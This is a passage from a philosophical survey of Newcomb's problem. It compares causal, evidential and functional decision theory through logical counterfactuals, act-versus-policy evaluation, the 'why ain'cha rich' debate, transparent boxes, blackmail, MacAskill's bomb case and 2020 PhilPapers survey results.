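Another approach starts from the fact that Joe doesn't yet know what his function returns. People are often uncertain about mathematical facts they haven't worked out, such as a distant digit of π. If Joe could assign sensible probabilities to such facts, he could treat "my function returns 'one-box'" as an open possibility, even if it is a contradiction. Benson-Tilsen hoped that a theory of this *logical uncertainty* would help. So did Soares and Fallenstein, although they weren't sure that a general method of reasoning about counterpossibles exists.

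*Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* (2018) argues that logical counterfactuals are more about what the agent knows than about the physical world. Two players each choose A or B, and each gets 10 if both choose A and nothing otherwise. Suppose both will in fact choose A. If you know only that the other player will choose as you do, you should think that they would choose B if you did. If you know only that the other player will choose A, you should think that they would choose A even if you chose B. The players are the same in both cases, so the answers differ only because of what you know.

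This fits Newcomb's problem, where Joe knows that the forecast probably matches his choice but doesn't know what the forecast is. It may also explain why people find some counterpossibles easy to evaluate. But a two-boxer can object that Joe's ignorance of what is in the box doesn't make its contents depend on him. And if Joe only conditions on his function's output, he reasons as an evidential decision theorist does, so a functional decision theorist who wants to smoke in the lesion case needs more than conditioning.

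The logic that Huang and Wen published in June 2026 takes up the question from the other side, by adding impossible worlds. Non-vacuists such as Daniel Nolan had already done this, with the condition that every possible world is nearer than any impossible one, so that ordinary counterfactuals keep their usual logic. Huang and Wen object that earlier systems tend to treat all impossibilities alike. They divide worlds into three layers:

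- worlds that are possible in the usual sense
- worlds that break some deep necessity but still obey classical logic, such as one where gold has atomic number 50
- worlds where classical logic itself fails

In the second layer we can still reason normally. Huang and Wen want to be able to say, for example, that gold would still be a metal if its atomic number were 50. In the third, a sentence and its negation can both be true without everything else being true. An extension of the system also requires every "if" clause to pick out at least one world, so that no counterpossible is true merely because its "if" clause picks out none.

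Joe would presumably want his supposition to belong to the second layer. He could then infer that if his function returned "one-box", and the Predictor had worked out its output correctly, the Predictor would have forecast one-boxing. But a world where classical logic holds and his function returns "one-box" must violate some of the arithmetic that in fact determines the output. The logic doesn't specify which parts of arithmetic to give up, because the user has to supply the *selection function*, which picks out the relevant worlds for each "if" clause. The logic also contains no probabilities. Joe could use it to suppose that his function returns "one-box" without having to conclude that pigs can fly, but he would still have to decide whether the opaque box is full in the selected worlds.

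## Whether should judges the act or the policy

Suppose Joe accepts everything a functional decision theorist tells him about what would happen if his decision function returned "one-box". He can still ask how this bears on what he should do now that the Predictor has filled the boxes. He might think that "one-box" is the best output for his function, but that taking both boxes is still the best act. To object, the functional decision theorist has to argue that an act is right if it comes from the best function.

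### Four things to judge

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* borrows a distinction from moral philosophy between a standard of success and a method for meeting it. In chess, whoever checkmates the other king wins, but a beginner who thinks only about checkmate will lose to someone who follows rules such as "don't bring your queen out early". Similarly, a utilitarian may believe that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, but may produce more wellbeing by almost never lying than by working out the effects of each lie.

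What Joe "should" do therefore depends on what we are judging.

| What "should" judges | Question | Answer in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| The act, given all the facts | Which act would get Joe more, given what is in the box? | Two boxes, on the causal reading of "would" |
| The act, given Joe's beliefs | Which act has the highest expected utility? | Two boxes on CDT, one on EDT and FDT |
| The policy | Which rule should Joe have when the Predictor studies him? | One box |
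| The design | What kind of agent should someone build to face the Predictor? | A one-boxer |

The last two answers assume that the policy or design is in place before the forecast. Causal decision theorists can then accept these answers, because a one-boxing policy causes the Predictor to fill the box. In a dialogue in the comments on *Can you control the past*, two friends who believe in CDT agree that they should take both boxes if the problem takes them by surprise, but should commit to one-boxing if they get the chance. One of them then asks why they don't commit right now, just in case. CDT does give them some reason to, but unless the commitment binds them, it will also recommend breaking it once they are in front of the boxes.

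MacAskill thinks we can judge both the act and the policy. He proposes a *global* version of CDT, in which we judge acts, characters and rules each by their own causal consequences. It might be right to defect in a particular prisoner's dilemma and also right to be a cooperative person, for example because other people can tell what you are like and treat you accordingly. On this view, a one-boxer may have the best disposition, but one-boxing is still irrational.

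A functional decision theorist rejects this separation. MacAskill compares her position to rule consequentialism, on which an act is right if it follows the best set of rules, even when breaking them would do more good. Some moral philosophers are rule consequentialists, so the comparison doesn't refute her, but she needs to defend judging an act by the policy it follows even when another act would have a better outcome.

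### The act in light of all the facts

Moral philosophers often use an objective "ought" that depends on all the facts, including those the agent doesn't know. If a patient has an undiscoverable allergy to a drug, the doctor ought in this sense to give a different one. Schwarz observes in *One-boxing and objective consequentialism* that people naturally define this "ought" with a counterfactual. The agent ought to do whatever *would* lead to the best outcome if she did it. An indicative conditional wouldn't work, because what we should expect if she does something depends on what we know.

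Schwarz uses this to argue against one-boxing. Suppose the boxes contain doses of a vaccine instead of dollars, and the agent cares only about doing the most good. Whatever is in the opaque box, taking both would provide 1,000 more doses. So in the objective sense she ought to take both, and she can work this out without knowing what is in the opaque box. But according to EDT, taking both would be irrational. Schwarz accepts that this isn't a contradiction, but he finds it unappealing that a morally perfect agent could be irrational for doing what she knows she ought to. He thinks the argument applies to every theory that recommends one-boxing.

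An evidentialist might reply that it is sometimes rational to do what one knows isn't objectively best. Suppose a doctor has three drugs. The first would partly cure her patient, another would cure him completely, and another would kill him. If she can't tell the last two apart, she should give the first, though she knows it isn't the best. But this doctor doesn't know *which* drug is best, whereas the agent with the vaccine knows which act is. Spencer and Wells, whose work inspired Schwarz's example, also defend two-boxing in *Why Take Both Boxes?* by linking rational choice to guidance and to the value an act would actually have, even though they think the causal dominance principle has counterexamples.

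A one-boxer who accepts backtracking counterfactuals can also reply that two-boxing isn't objectively best, because the opaque box would have been full if the agent had taken only that box. But if the box is actually empty, she has to ignore this when she works out what the agent ought to do, which is odd for an "ought" that is supposed to take account of all the facts.

### Why aren't two-boxers rich?

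One-boxers usually leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand. If two-boxers are so smart, one-boxers ask, why aren't they rich?

David Lewis answered in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. By the time they chose, there was no million to take, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He quoted Gibbard and Harper's moral that if someone is very good at predicting behavior and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Lewis preferred to say "pre-rewarded", since the Predictor fills the box before anyone acts.

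Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, illustrates the reply with a game he calls Bluecomb. An observer puts $1 million in the opaque box if he judges that the player has blue eyes, and nothing otherwise. One player, Blue, has blue eyes and always takes one box, while another, Green, has green eyes and always takes both. Blue becomes far richer, but only because of her eyes, and she wastes $1,000 every time she plays. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is similar. If the Predictor looks for a certain property of the brain, one-boxers are rich because they tend to have that property and the Predictor gives better opportunities to people who have it.

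The game shows that wealth isn't always a sign of good decisions. But Green's eye color has nothing to do with how she thinks about the boxes, whereas the property the Predictor looks for in Newcomb's problem is connected with how people choose. Even EDT recommends two-boxing to Green, who knows what color her eyes are. A one-boxer can therefore accept what Wells says about Bluecomb and deny that Newcomb's problem is relevantly similar.

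Gallow (2019), in *Riches and Rationality*, has a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe, argue about which comparison is fair. They have been on a game show where the transparent box holds $10,000 and the predictions are 90% reliable. Erica thinks it is fair to compare people who have the same options, evidence and values. Chloe thinks she should compare the two acts over the same run of games. The average winnings are:

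| | From one-boxing | From two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| With the boxes a one-boxer can expect | $900,000 | $910,000 |
| With the boxes a two-boxer can expect | $100,000 | $110,000 |

Erica compares $900,000 with $110,000, while Chloe compares the two amounts within each row, as in Jeffrey's test of ratifiability. Chloe later gives up this simple proposal, but she still holds that rational people are those who *create* more wealth in the long run, though they may not end up with more.

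Perhaps we could agree that a comparison is fair if people's circumstances differ only in what they decide and in whatever their decisions make a difference to. This handles Bluecomb, since nobody's decision makes a difference to their own eye color. But in Newcomb's problem we would have to ask whether Joe's decision makes a difference to what is in the opaque box. His decision has no causal influence on the contents but is strong evidence about them, and the two sides already disagree about whether causal influence or evidence is what matters. The argument from riches therefore seems unlikely to persuade anyone who isn't already inclined to take one box.

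Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, argues that some philosophers can't use Lewis's reply that two-boxers had no opportunity to get the million. In a Frankfurt case, someone is ready to make a person choose a particular act if she shows signs of choosing differently, but never needs to intervene. Defenders of these cases typically claim that the person is responsible for what she did even though she had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who grants that she lacked the opportunity can't use Lewis's reply. The reply is still available to people who deny that Frankfurt cases take away opportunities.

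### A game that is fair to both sides

Wells also tries to turn the argument from riches against evidentialists. In his game, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a check for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The player can buy the box for $3,000 or take it free. Either way she gets what is inside, so buying it seems absurd.

A Predictor then forecasts whether she will buy the box, and controls a light. If the box holds the check and the Predictor expects her to take it free, the light is on. If the box holds the invoice and the Predictor expects her to buy it, the light is off. In the other two cases, another coin toss determines whether the light is on. She may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

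If the Predictor is perfectly reliable, the values on EDT are as follows.

| | Buy the box | Take it free |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the light | −$2,000 | $1,000 |
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

If the light is on, buying the box would show that the Predictor expected the purchase, and in that case the light would be on only if the box held the check. Taking the box free would leave a one in three chance that it held the invoice. So an evidentialist who sees the light on will buy the box, and she will also buy it if she sees the light off. She can foresee this, but before looking she wants to take the box free, so she pays $2,000 not to look. She then takes the box free and loses $1,000 on average. A causal decision theorist looks at the light, takes the box free, and gains $1,000 on average. The coin gives them both the same chance of a check, so Wells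 concludes that the evidentialist is poorer because she makes worse decisions.

One defense of EDT is that evidentialists do badly only because they can't bind themselves. An evidentialist who could choose her whole plan in advance would look at the light, take the box for free and do just as well as a causal decision theorist. Wells replies that the causal decision theorist can't bind herself either, yet she doesn't lose money. This is a good reply on behalf of CDT, but it doesn't work against updateless EDT, which evaluates a whole policy from the start and so recommends the profitable choice.

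In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed denies that Wells's example describes a decision problem in which evidentialists do worse than causal decision theorists with the same opportunities. He derives four possible problems from the example and argues that evidentialists do at least as well in each, though typically with better opportunities. He also offers a case in which causal decision theorists have the same opportunities as evidentialists but end up poorer.

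Even if Wells is right about his example, it is awkward for causal theorists to rely on it. When Ahmed described two successive choices in which CDT loses money, Weirich defended the theory by saying that an agent controls a sequence of choices only indirectly. Wells's evidentialist also loses money over two choices, so she can use the same defense.

### Two irrational professors

*Newcomb University* (Elga, 2020) presents the dispute as a short play. In it, Professor Causey keeps putting his finger in special electrical outlets that scan people's brains as they approach.

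| | Outlet predicted a touch | Outlet predicted no touch |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't touch it | Slightly stronger shock | Nothing happens |
| Touches it | Ordinary shock | Pleasant melody |

Touching an outlet is better whatever it predicted, so Causey touches every outlet he passes. He always gets a shock, and nobody has ever heard the melody. Students who haven't taken his course in causal decision theory leave the outlets alone and are unharmed.

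His colleague Professor Evidentia wants to fire a stun gun at a visitor, for the visitor's own good. A device has already predicted whether she would fire. If it predicted that she would, it left the visitor alone last week, and if it predicted that she wouldn't, it gave the visitor twenty equally painful shocks. Evidentia reasons that if she fires, the visitor will almost certainly have had only one shock in total. The visitor remembers last week and begs her not to fire, but Evidentia puts her fingers in her ears when the visitor tries to tell her what happened. Either answer would convince her that firing was pointless, so she wouldn't fire, and the device would probably have predicted that and given the visitor the twenty shocks.

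Causey and Evidentia both seem ridiculous, yet their situations have the same structure. Touching the outlet corresponds to two-boxing, and firing the stun gun corresponds to one-boxing. Anyone who thinks Causey should leave the outlets alone should apparently also think Evidentia should fire. Elga suspects that the details mislead us in at least one of the cases, and he doesn't conclude that both theories are false. For example, we may find it hard to believe that Causey's outlets aren't ordinary. If Causey took the possibility that they are ordinary seriously enough, CDT would also advise him not to touch them, a point Elga credits to Adam Bales, among others. Elga concludes that each side needs to explain why the opposite choice is so tempting, as well as why its own is right.

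### Stating the two-boxer's aim

In *Two-boxing is irrational*, Noonan judges the act by whether the agent can justify it with an aim stated without a counterfactual. A one-boxer can easily do this, because he aims to get a million dollars and doesn't expect to get it by taking both boxes. The two-boxer expects to get $1,000, but that can't be why he prefers two-boxing, since he accepts that he will almost certainly get much more if he takes one box. His only distinctive aim is to get more than he *would* by taking one box, which can't be stated without a counterfactual.

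Noonan contrasts this with David Hume's story about two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Neither trusts the other to return a favor, so neither helps, and both lose their harvests. A farmer who stays at home can still say that he wants a day of leisure. The outcome is unfortunate, but his choice is justified because he can state his aim without a counterfactual.

Noonan's argument depends on the box being opaque. If the two-boxer could see that it was empty, he could say he was taking both boxes because he wanted more than nothing, and he would know that one-boxing wouldn't get him that. So the argument, like EDT, supports one-boxing only while the agent doesn't know what the Predictor did.

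### When both boxes are transparent

Suppose Joe can see a million dollars in the second box, which the Predictor put there because it forecast that he would take only that box. If he takes both boxes, he will certainly get $1,001,000. CDT and EDT recommend taking both, and they would recommend the same if he saw that the second box was empty. FDT recommends taking only the second box.

We can see why by comparing policies. Suppose the Predictor forecasts what Joe would do *on seeing the million* and is right 99% of the time, and Joe takes both boxes whenever the second is empty. If Joe's policy is to leave the $1,000 when he sees the million, he gets 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010 on average. If his policy is to take both, he gets 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000. A functional decision theorist thinks Joe should follow the better policy even after he has seen the money.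 Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people who follow functional decision theory will almost always see a full box, whereas those who follow CDT or EDT will almost always see an empty one.

Schwarz replies that we can also compare people who face the same boxes. Among people who see a million, those who take both boxes get $1,000 more than those who take one, and the same is true among people who see an empty box. So it is unclear whether followers of FDT do better. They are more likely to find a million in the box, but whatever they find, they leave with $1,000 less than they could have taken.

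An evidentialist who can choose whether to look inside the opaque box knows that she will take both boxes if she looks, which is evidence that she would find it empty. Wells calculates that if the Predictor is 90% reliable, she will pay up to $799,000 to keep the box closed. By her own standards she would do better with a policy of looking and then taking one box, but she can't follow that policy while acting on EDT.

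When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, many of the one-boxers agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also supported one-boxing with transparent boxes. They were thinking about the benefits of being committed to one-boxing, so they weren't evidentialists. This suggests at least some people take one box because they are judging a policy.

### Refusing to pay a blackmailer

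Schwarz finds FDT's advice about blackmail harder to accept. In his example, you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and someone demands $1 to keep quiet. The blackmailer predicts people's reactions extremely well and usually leaves alone anyone who would refuse. You are certain that you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing won't protect you in the future. FDT recommends refusing, because if your function returned "refuse", you probably wouldn't have received the demand. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay, because you have already received the demand and can no longer choose to avoid it.

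FDT gives this advice only if the blackmailer predicts very accurately. Suppose that ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000 and that the blackmailer is wrong about 1% of the people who would pay and 1% of those who would refuse. A policy of refusing leads to ruin 1% of the time, so it costs $10,000 on average, while a policy of paying costs 99 cents. With these figures, FDT also recommends paying. It recommends refusing only if the blackmailer makes fewer than about one mistake in a million. This doesn't answer Schwarz, who can assume a blackmailer that accurate, but it means that functional decision theorists needn't refuse every small demand.

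A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that if the blackmailer is never wrong, people who would refuse never receive a demand, so they never suffer for refusing. If the blackmailer is sometimes wrong, they suffer for it only rarely. Schwarz answered that he had the second case in mind and agreed that selfish people who follow FDT often do better on average. But he would rather test a theory by how well its followers do across many decision problems, however those problems came about. He thinks selfish followers of CDT generally do better by that test. He admits he can't prove his test is the right one.

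Another defender of FDT argued that when you receive the demand, you might be only a hypothetical person whose reaction the blackmailer is considering, and that you probably are if you refuse. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real. The argument would be stronger if the blackmailer ran a detailed simulation of you, but a shrewd judge of character could predict your reaction without creating anyone who might mistake himself for you.

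Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the dilemma at hand. This excludes, for example, problems in which someone punishes people just for following FDT. Schwarz objects that the claim depends on what "depends" means. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on a box whose contents the agent can't influence.

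Schwarz also gives a case in which following FDT seems to make people worse off. Suppose having a child would make you miserable, but you would rather be miserable than not exist. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, you probably wouldn't exist, so FDT recommends having one. You will therefore be miserable, whereas someone in your position who followed CDT would not. The same commenter objected that the story needs an endless line of ancestors who all reasoned this way. The objection is fair if everyone follows FDT without mistakes, but Schwarz requires only that your father probably chose for this reason.

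### MacAskill's bomb

The most extreme example comes from MacAskill. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. The right one is empty, and taking it costs $100. A Predictor, now long dead, simulated you and put a bomb in the left box if and only if she predicted that you would take the right one. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she expected you to take the right box and so put a bomb in the left. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

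CDT and EDT recommend paying $100 and living. FDT recommends taking the left box. If your function returned "left", there would almost certainly have been no bomb, and you would have saved $100. If burning to death is as bad for you as losing D dollars, the policy of taking the left box has an expected cost of D/10^24 dollars, which is less than $100 as long as D is below 10^26.

MacAskill thinks this breaks *Guaranteed Payoffs*, a rule he believes any plausible theory should respect. Under this rule, if you are certain of your situation and of what each act will get you, you should choose the act that gets you the most. You don't need a theory of expected utility to make that choice, because there is no uncertainty left. He considers FDT's advice here less plausible than the worst advice of either CDT or EDT.

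*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* treats this kind of objection as a misunderstanding and emphasizes that the agent's act and the prediction both depend on the agent's decision procedure in such problems. That explains how FDT arrives at its advice, but MacAskill describes the dependence himself and still rejects the advice.

In a fuller defense, Demski argues that we should judge a decision by the probabilities that define the problem, before the agent learns anything. In his view, a description of a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it. The bomb problem includes an error rate, so there must be other possible outcomes, and in almost all of them someone with a policy of taking the left box keeps her $100 and her life.

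MacAskill objects that people should act on what they know now. If you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches but have since learned that you prefer hummus, you should choose hummus. Demski agrees, because choosing whichever you turn out to like is the best policy even by your original probabilities. His view therefore doesn't require ignoring evidence in general, since in most situations the best policy is to act on what you have learned. The bomb is different because someone else responded in advance to how you would act on what you learned. But Demski's answer gives the person looking at the bomb a reason to burn only if she cares how her policy does in situations that she knows aren't hers.

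Another commenter noticed that the story doesn't specify what the *simulated* person saw. If the simulation showed her an empty left box, she would have taken it. In that case, a real person who sees a bomb knows that the Predictor made a mistake, and even a theory that evaluates policies recommends the right box. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* removes the ambiguity by stating that the Predictor predicted what you would do if you saw a bomb.

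If the simulated person also saw a bomb, you can't be sure that you aren't the simulation. The commenter thinks a selfish person would still take the right box, since doing so saves her life if she is real and makes no difference to her if she is simulated. Updateless decision theory can't represent this kind of selfishness, because its utilities depend on what happens in the world, not on which person in it she is. The commenter thinks this may not matter for designing an AI but could matter for people, who plausibly care about themselves in this way.

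### What would a designer build?

Schwarz suggests reading the claim that FDT does better as a claim about which decision rule an engineer should give an agent that has to do well over its lifetime. But he points out that the engineer could also change what the agent *wants*. A proud agent that would rather be ruined than give in can refuse to pay blackmailers while following CDT. If each twin in a prisoner's dilemma cares about the other's sentence as much as its own, both will keep quiet if they follow CDT. For a world like ours, Schwarz would build an agent that follows CDT and cares what happens to others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

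Yudkowsky and Soares ask which theory you would want a beloved daughter to follow. MacAskill answers that it depends on what the world is like and on what you know. If a Predictor had already filled her boxes and you didn't know what was inside, you might hope she followed EDT or FDT. If you could see inside, you would hope she followed CDT, because you would know she could get another $1,000.

So what a designer should build depends on how the designer answers the same questions. Salamon described this in 2009 as a regress. To decide which "should" to build into Joe, you have to consider what would happen if you built him differently, so your own "would" affects your choice. A CDT designer who builds Joe before the Predictor studies him will make him a one-boxer, because his design causes the forecast. If the Predictor has already made a forecast about whatever she is going to build, she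 will make him a two-boxer. An FDT designer would build a one-boxer in both cases, provided the forecast depends on her own decision function. Salamon didn't think the regress was vicious. We can learn something by asking which kinds of agent would build which others, even without starting from a neutral designer.

Salamon also explained when it makes sense for a designer to build an agent that considers what it could, would and should do. She assumed that Joe's internal wiring makes a difference only through the acts he performs and, possibly, the acts he would have performed in other situations. You can then give him any calculation that produces the acts you want, including the one you would have done to choose his policy. If he does that one, he estimates what would happen if he followed a policy by estimating what would have happened if you had built him to follow it. He therefore means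 the same thing by "would" as you do, and he acts on the policy you would have chosen. Salamon identified this with updateless decision theory.

The assumption fails if the calculation itself matters. Joe's circuits might give off enough heat to affect the outcome, or a Predictor might reward agents for how they think rather than what they would do. A bundle of wires that doesn't consider alternatives might then do better. Even if only the policy matters, a designer with unlimited time could give Joe a list of what to do in every situation. Having him deliberate saves the designer from drawing up that list.

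### Counting philosophers

In the 2020 survey of philosophers, 39.0% of the 1,071 people who answered the question on Newcomb's problem favored two boxes and 31.2% favored one, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. Another 714 skipped the question or said they weren't familiar enough with it. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that among the 48 respondents who specialized in decision theory, 73% favored two boxes and 21% favored one.

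The specialists' preference for two-boxing is some evidence in its favor, since they presumably know the arguments best. But it may also reflect what their teachers believed, or who chooses to study decision theory. With only 48 specialists, each one accounts for about two percentage points of the result.

The survey question was "one box or two boxes?", without specifying whether the answer should judge the act or the policy. Someone who would take both boxes herself but build an agent that takes one could reasonably have chosen either answer. The one-boxers may include evidentialists, functional decision theorists and people who, like Schwarz's students, think they should stick to a good commitment. These groups would not all give the same answer if both boxes were transparent.
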